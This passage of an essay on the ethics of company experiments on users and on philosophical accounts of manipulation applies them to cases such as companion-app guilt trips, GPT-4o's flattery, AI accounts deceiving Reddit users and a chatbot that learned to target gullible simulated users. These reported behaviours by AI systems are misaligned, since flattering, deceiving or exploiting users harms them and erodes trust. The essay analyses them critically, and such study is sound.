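Each Facebook user was in about ten experiments at any time, according to a 2015 figure that Meyer cites, so asking for consent to every test would be tiresome. Meyer suggests asking once for consent to kinds of tests instead. A company could explain, in a separate research agreement, that users may see different versions of a page and that it will record how long they stay. A short quiz would check that people had understood. This would be far better than a clause in the terms of service, but it wouldn't cover a test that involved lying, and the choice isn't very free if every comparable service demands the same consent.

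23andMe's general terms cover research on its own products, but customers must opt in separately before it uses their individual data to contribute to general knowledge. A social network could likewise try a change on volunteers first and extend it to other users if the results looked good, though the volunteers may not be typical.

An opt-out demands less of the company, but it protects only people who know about it. In 2016 the note-taking app Evernote announced that selected employees would read some users' notes to check its machine learning, unless users opted out. After protests, it promised to ask people to opt in. Benbunan-Fich proposes a consent tool modelled on websites' cookie notices, a shared code of conduct and an independent board to represent users. Cookie notices are not an encouraging model, because many people click through them without reading.

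If asking for consent beforehand would spoil a test, researchers can still explain it afterwards. For *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022), researchers slowed down people's devices without telling them, because any mention of speed would have changed how they behaved. The ethics board required a full explanation at the end. Participants could then withdraw silently, in which case the researchers never received their data.

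Few people may want to withdraw their data after a debriefing. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo report on an earlier experiment in which researchers told people they were evaluating online games but actually tested their reactions to security warnings. After the debriefing, 769 participants answered a question about the use of their data. Fifteen objected to the experiment but let the researchers use their data, and only four kept theirs out of the results. These people had volunteered for a study, though not the one they thought, so customers who had never volunteered might object more often. Still, the figures give companies little reason to fear that debriefing would ruin their data. Meyer, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), says that managers' resistance to debriefing does not entitle academics who work with them to mislead or avoid an ethics board.

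### Consulting people and stopping early

Companies can also ask people what they think of a test before running it. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo began doing this in 2012, and after their first survey they decided that a study they already had approval for was no longer worth the risk. They also have some evidence that such surveys predict how participants will react. Among survey respondents who hadn't heard of Facebook's experiment, 7% thought the security-warning study should not go ahead, as did between 3% and 8% of its participants. According to Esade, Simonsohn's work also suggests that users' reactions to company experiments are highly predictable. But respondents can judge a test only from its description, so a survey won't reveal harms that the company hasn't foreseen.

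It makes sense to consult a particular group about tests that affect it. Before studying trends among LGBT users, Facebook asked prominent LGBT organisations whether the research would be valuable and what data to collect, according to an account by Jackman and a colleague, Lauri Kanerva, that Meyer cites. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes how medical researchers handle trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. They involve the public in proportion to the risk, use the lowest dose that will work, watch participants closely and try to protect third parties. The rule about doses would have been a reason against Facebook's heaviest filtering.

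Watching for harm is only useful if someone has decided when to stop. Suppose that 1% of users normally report a chatbot's replies as upsetting, and that a company tests a new version with 10,000 users in each arm. It expects about 100 reports from each. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 14

so the company might stop if the new version draws 28 more reports than the old one. A version that upsets 20 extra people will usually get through. With a million users in each arm, the company would almost certainly detect the same rise, but by then 2,000 extra people would have been upset.

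Van de Poel's advice to increase the number of subjects gradually makes small harms harder to catch early. A company can start with a small group to catch severe harms, then expand the test and check again at each step. Neither Schroepfer nor Jackman mentions a stopping rule when describing Facebook's process.

### Whether strict rules would drive testing underground

Meyer's main objection to applying the Common Rule to companies is that they would relabel their research as quality improvement and publish less of it, so the public would know less about how these services affect people. The worry is plausible because under Facebook's 2014 rules, working with an academic triggered extra review, which gave managers who wanted to move quickly a reason to leave academics out.

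This is a strong argument against rules based on purpose or on who runs the test. It is much weaker against rules based on deception or risk, because those would apply whether or not a company published its results. A company might still hide the test altogether, and regulators would need access to its records to prevent that.

Strict rules could also discourage companies from testing at all. Meyer gives the example of Greg Linden, an early Amazon engineer who wanted to recommend products based on what was already in a customer's basket. A senior executive forbade it, expecting the recommendations to distract customers from checking out. Linden tested them anyway, and they did so well that Amazon was losing a noticeable amount of money by not having them.

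Companies are unlikely to give up such profitable tests because of some extra paperwork, but they might well give up tests that look for harm, such as a study of whether a feed makes teenagers unhappy. Tests for harm earn nothing, could embarrass the company, and would be among the most likely to trigger a review of sensitive research. Regulators could reduce this risk by making approval quick for studies that only measure the effects of an existing service, and reserving the demanding review for tests that add a new risk.

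## What makes an influence manipulative: the main accounts tested on the cases

Whether a company needs consent for a test and whether it is manipulating its users are separate questions. A companion app that answers every goodbye with the same guilt trip manipulates people, even if the company never measures the effect and so isn't running an experiment. A hospital that secretly gave unconscious patients a new drug to see whether they recovered faster would wrong them badly, but it wouldn't be manipulating them, because it wouldn't influence any of their decisions.

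The working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, but it does not specify what counts as bypassing or exploiting. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed more exact accounts, each of which fits some of the cases well and others poorly.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it if they tried to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are open, because someone who hears an argument or a threat usually knows that another person wants something. People who find out they were manipulated tend to feel "played".

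On this account, deception is one kind of manipulation, because planting a false belief is a way of hiding an influence. OkCupid's false match scores therefore count as manipulative. The account also requires that the influence exploit a weakness, which excludes some harmless cases. A faster page, for example, raises sales without obviously exploiting a flaw in shoppers' judgement. Researchers still use definitions of this kind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

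The companion apps' guilt trips are harder to fit into this account. When a user says goodbye and the chatbot replies that it needs them, the appeal to guilt is obvious, yet it still keeps people talking.

Susser and colleagues suspect that anyone who seems to manipulate openly has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. This doesn't fit the apps well, because they don't disguise the guilt trip. A better defence of their account is that the apps hide something else, such as the company's commercial interest in another minute of conversation. Some philosophers think that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) answers them with the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. The parents know exactly what the teenager wants, and the nagging wears them down anyway. A user who understands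 a companion app's business model may likewise find it hard to leave.

Klenk has a more general objection in *(Online) Manipulation*. If manipulation has to be hidden, a user who spots the trick has not been manipulated, so whether a company manipulates depends on how alert its customers are. Governments might conclude that they should educate the public and leave companies alone. Susser and colleagues can reply that a company that tries and fails to manipulate people still deserves blame for the attempt. That seems right, but it doesn't help with people who see through an influence and give in to it anyway. Klenk imagines Zaire, a marketing expert about to turn 30, who knows exactly why she keeps seeing adverts for baby products online. She had no plans to have children, but the adverts make her doubt that decision.

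### Too little reflection

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) drops the requirement that manipulation be secret. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently" involve people's ability to think a choice over, and the less it involves that ability, the more manipulative it is. Sunstein relies on the common distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slower, deliberate thinking. Manipulators often aim at the first and try to avoid the second. The guilt trips now count as manipulative, however obvious they are, because they work by making people feel bad about leaving rather than by giving them a reason to stay.

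If a lack of deliberation is enough to make an influence manipulative, ordinary design may count as manipulation too. Designers choose colours, layouts and headlines largely to catch the eye, and few hope to prompt reflection. In *Manipulating System 2 and the Illusion of Caveat Emptor*, Van Osselaer replied to Sunstein that by this standard "you can't not manipulate", because almost anything a marketer does, including the order in which facts appear, changes what people notice and therefore what they choose.

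Sunstein guards against this result with the word "sufficiently". Without it, the definition would cover a friend who recommends a restaurant in a cheerful voice. He thinks default settings generally aren't manipulative as long as nobody hides anything, because there has to be some default and people reject the ones they dislike if opting out is easy. Redesigning a website to draw customers to the most expensive products is a borderline case.

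The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every way of influencing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a social network has to put some post first, but it can still do wrong by choosing one that plays on a user's insecurity.

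How much reflection is sufficient remains a matter of judgement. Sunstein accepts that manipulation, so defined, is everywhere, and that banning it would do more harm than good. The objection becomes serious when manipulators serve their own interests and succeed in bypassing people's deliberation. It also depends on the relationship. Everyone knows what a car advert is for, but someone who studied psychology to steer their friends would be misusing the friendship. This suggests a stricter standard for companion apps, which are presented as friends, than for a shop's home page. On this reading, Sunstein's account rules out much less ordinary design than van Osselaer fears, but it gives designers no rule for telling in advance whether a page is objectionable.

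Sunstein includes Facebook's emotion experiment in a list of conduct that can count as manipulative. But in a footnote to the same article, he excludes attempts to change someone's mood without influencing their choices. Facebook wanted to see what people would write after it filtered their feeds, and it wasn't trying to get them to write anything in particular. So by his account the experiment is manipulative only if altering what people choose to post, in order to measure the change, counts as influencing their choices. Critics don't have to settle this to object that Facebook experimented on people without asking them.

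### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes manipulation as trying to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings, as if they were levers. On this account, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it.

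In one of Noggle's examples, Jill worries that her employer may lay people off. When she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the possible layoffs so that she will be too anxious to resist his choice. He tells her nothing false, and her anxiety may be reasonable, but he manipulates her by making it influence an unrelated decision.

This account fits several of the cases well. OkCupid gave people false beliefs about each other. The AI accounts on Reddit gave readers false beliefs about the people they were arguing with, and sympathy for victims who didn't exist. A companion app that makes someone feel guilty for going to bed produces an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, so it counts as manipulative even though the user can see it happening.

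Nagging and peer pressure are harder to explain, since a parent who finally buys the phone may have no faulty belief or emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposed in 2025 that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. That may describe someone who meant to stop talking to a chatbot and couldn't. It fits less well with the many people who stayed a little longer to say goodbye politely, because they may have thought politeness was worth a few seconds.

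The larger difficulty is that Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt, and OpenAI apparently never meant its GPT-4o update to flatter anyone. On a strict reading, then, nobody manipulated the users it flattered, although some of them formed the sort of belief that a human flatterer would have tried to produce.

The Encyclopedia describes the same problem with an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and page designs and keeps whichever increases some target behaviour. It could easily end up with a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it on purpose. One could insist that manipulation requires intent and deny that this is manipulation, or say that manipulation doesn't require intent. Two intermediate proposals are to call it manipulation in a looser sense, or to blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. The philosopher Marcia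 Baron's account of how people manipulate each other in ordinary life supports the last proposal. She argues that people can manipulate others without meaning to mislead them, if they are set on getting their way and reckless about how.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk builds a definition on that kind of carelessness. Someone manipulates another person if they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method shows the person any reasons for it. A manipulator may choose a method very carefully for its effectiveness, without caring whether it helps the other person see why they should do it. Because the word "carelessness" had misled some readers on this point, Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renamed it "indifference". The same essay replaced the manipulator's intention with the function of the influence in the definition, so that software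 can manipulate people even if nobody planned the result.

Klenk's account describes automated A/B testing better than the others do, because in such a test a version that gives users a good reason to come back has no advantage over one that makes them anxious. Klenk suggests testing a meditation app's push messages by asking whether the designers would still have chosen them if the messages had revealed no reasons to meditate. By Klenk's definition, the messages are manipulative if the answer is yes, though the manuscript prints "no".

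The definition fits engagement-based ranking almost automatically, but it also fits such different practices that it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Twitter's formula fits because it contains no term for whether a post shows the reader a reason to look at it. Bing's longer ad headlines also fit. They may have given searchers better reasons to click or not, by telling them more about each advert, but Bing kept them because they raised revenue. Even a feed that ranked posts by what users say they want might fit, since its purpose would be to please people and not to show them reasons.

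Klenk accepts that many sales and much of parenting will count as manipulative, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but it makes the word less useful, because a regulator who proved that a feed was manipulative in Klenk's sense would still have to prove that it was wrong. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding an overly broad category for AI systems "remains a key challenge".

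The account may be more useful as advice to designers. Before a company launches the notification that performed best in a test, designers could ask whether it gives users anything they would regard as a reason to open the app. "Maya answered your question" does, unlike "You won't believe what you're missing".

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation by AI systems can differ, rather than offering a single definition, and explain why each dimension is hard to measure.

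A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from what the system does, through what that changes, to its reward. If a recommender is rewarded only for the next click, no path to the reward runs through the user's habits, because habits take longer than one click to form. Rewarding it for all clicks over a year creates that path, and making the user dependent on the app could then increase its reward. Companies have moved towards long-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that this may allow slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect. The warning also applies to OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

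An incentive to manipulate isn't enough for manipulation, since a system may never discover how to act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, which they define without requiring a mind. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One possible test, adapted from other researchers' work on agency, is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. By this standard, an influence that a system tries once at random is an accident, but it looks intended if the system keeps using it because it works.

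It isn't always clear which system to examine. Each model may only be predicting the next click, while the company repeatedly retrains it, adjusts it and keeps the versions that earn more. Carroll and colleagues think this outer loop could produce long-term manipulation by itself. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, where both the training and the choice of A/B test winner favoured flattery. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible even when people speak of a system's intent.

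Covertness, the third dimension, is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues suspect that manipulation requires it. They argue that when people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The claim about coercion seems wrong. A user who resents a chatbot's guilt trip but stays another minute hasn't been coerced, because they could have closed the app at any time. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses some of the same dimensions to interpret Europe's ban on manipulative AI, treats covertness more cautiously, as a good proxy that sometimes backfires.

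Measuring harm requires comparing what happened to people with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues ask what "otherwise" means for a recommender. It could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social network at all, and whether a feed looks harmful might depend on which is chosen. Some proposals avoid this problem by counting every deliberate influence as manipulation. But that would make software manipulative if it put maths exercises in the best order for learning, even though such software is meant to change what students believe.

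Carroll and colleagues conclude that without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems are learning to manipulate people, and that precautions are probably justified. Carroll later helped run experiments in which a chatbot learned to single out gullible simulated users, which made this risk much more concrete.

### Autonomy, welfare and loyalty

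In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to critics, Sunstein (2016) separates the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it may be justified. Some philosophers think the second question matters more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, but only when it violates some other right. If that is true, courts and companies can judge a design without agreeing on a definition of manipulation, provided they know which right to look for.

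Susser and colleagues give most weight to autonomy, the ability to make decisions for reasons that one recognises as one's own. Manipulated people may lose money or time, but they have also acted for reasons they didn't understand, and this harms them even if the result is good. Susser and colleagues ask readers to imagine someone whose bad habit, which they had fought all their life, disappeared overnight. The person would be pleased, but might also be confused and suspicious. A benefit can outweigh the harm to autonomy, for example if manipulating someone is the only way to save their life.

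The philosopher Sarah Buss replies that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that a good deal of manipulation, including much of courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, also deny that manipulation always reduces autonomy, and want researchers to show by experiment when it does. Hancock co-wrote Facebook's emotion study. Their demand is reasonable if autonomy is a capacity that an influence might damage. It is less relevant if the complaint is that a company treats people like machines, using whatever gets the response it wants, since it can do that without damaging anyone's capacities.

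A second approach is to consider whether manipulation makes people worse off. Sunstein argues that it usually does, because people know their own situation and tastes better than the manipulator does, and manipulators tend to serve themselves. A manipulator who cared about the other person's interests could normally try persuasion instead. On this view, a kind manipulator who knew everything and never made mistakes would deserve praise. Online services don't meet that standard, but they can find out more about what their users want on reflection. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. The second question is less reliable, because a successful influence may change what people approve of.

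A third approach looks at what companies owe to people who depend on them. The law professor Jack Balkin proposes that the law treat large online services as "information fiduciaries". As Khan and Pozen (2019) explain in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doctors, lawyers and accountants have duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their patients and clients, and Balkin would give companies such as Facebook and Google similar duties to their users. A lawyer who told every client that their case was brilliant would breach such a duty, and the GPT-4o update involved similar flattery. The duty of care would also make proving intent less important, since a professional can fail a client through neglect.

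In a passage quoted in the LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen argue that the proposal would cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and that even this would require weakening directors' duties to shareholders, distorting the law on fiduciaries, or both. They also fear that people would become complacent about the companies' market power and surveillance-based business models, and give up on stronger regulation.

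The point about shareholders isn't decisive, because directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits, such as limits on pollution. The objection about business models is more serious. A doctor can usually earn a living by making patients better, but a service paid for by advertising earns more when people stay longer, whether or not they are glad of it. For a duty of loyalty to mean much, judges would have to forbid much of what such a company does every day. The duty also has a limited reach. It is based on users' trust in a service, so it might not have covered the Zurich researchers, who had no prior relationship with the people they deceived on Reddit.

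### A notification timed to a low mood

Suppose a social network's software infers from slow typing and late-night scrolling that a woman is feeling low. A friend of hers posted a photo at six in the evening. The app waits until eleven, when her mood drops, to notify her about it, because she is more likely to open the app when she feels low. The notification is true, and she can ignore it.

Such a design is feasible. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 Australian newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts.

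The table compares three versions of the notification. In the first, staff choose the timing because they know low mood makes people open the app. In the second, software tries different times and keeps the ones that work, and nobody at the company knows mood is involved. In the third, staff choose the timing on purpose but tell users plainly what they are doing and why. The first four rows concern whether the notification is manipulative, and the last three concern whether it is wrong.

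| Account | Staff choose it secretly | Software finds it | Staff choose it openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Not without intent | No |
| Too little reflection | Probably | Not without intent | Possibly |
| Attempt to induce a fault | If it is meant to tempt her against her judgement | No, as nobody attempts it | If it is meant to tempt her against her judgement |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
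| Autonomy | Yes | Probably | Less clearly |
| Welfare | If she regrets the visits | If she regrets the visits | If she regrets the visits |
| Loyalty | Yes | If the company should have noticed | Yes |

Even the secret version isn't manipulative on every account. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a psychiatrist's adverts appear only to people suspected of depression and only at their worst times of day, and they count it as manipulation. It is less clear whether the secret version is manipulative on Noggle's account. Jack made Jill anxious, whereas the app only waits until the woman is sad. If she thinks she ought to be asleep at eleven, and the company hopes to tempt her anyway, it is trying to produce a desire that conflicts with her judgement. If she thinks that seeing a friend's photo is just what she needs, the company may not be inducing any fault.

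The accounts disagree most about the version in which the software learns the timing by itself, because Sunstein and Susser et al. both require intent. The test of adaptation partly resolves this. Engineers could run the software on simulated users whose mood has no effect on whether they open the app. If the software stopped waiting for low moods, the engineers would know that it had been exploiting them. The company would then have to change the timing or knowingly keep it, and keeping it would turn the case into the first version. A company that never ran the check could keep denying intent, which is a good reason to give it a duty of care.

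Openness makes less difference than the hidden-influence account implies. A woman who knows why her phone buzzes at eleven may still feel too low to ignore it. A therapist would still be disloyal to her patients if she told them in advance that she would phone at their worst moments to sell them extra sessions.

To judge the notifications by their effect on welfare, the company has to ask users whether they are glad they opened them. Suppose the app sends 1,000 notifications at six. People open 200, and the next morning 80% of those who opened one are glad they did. When the app sends the same number at times when users' moods are low, people open 350, and 60% are glad.

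| Timing | Visits | Glad of it | Regret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in the evening | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| When mood is low | 350 | 210 | 140 |
| Difference | +150 | +50 | +100 |

An A/B test of engagement would show 150 extra visits, and a satisfaction survey would look acceptable because most people are still glad they came. The company would have to compare regret between the two arms to see that people regret two-thirds of the extra visits. The new timing could still be good on balance if the other third included lonely people who ended up talking to a friend, so the company would also have to ask how much each visit mattered.

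Consent can reverse most of these verdicts. Sunstein gives the example of an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. A woman who tends to withdraw from people when she is depressed might similarly ask the app to tell her about her friends' posts at those times. The software and messages could be the same as before, but the influence would no longer be hidden, the purpose would be hers, and a loyal adviser might do the same for her. Klenk's definition might still cover this case if the app timed its messages only for effect, but the manipulation would not be wrong.
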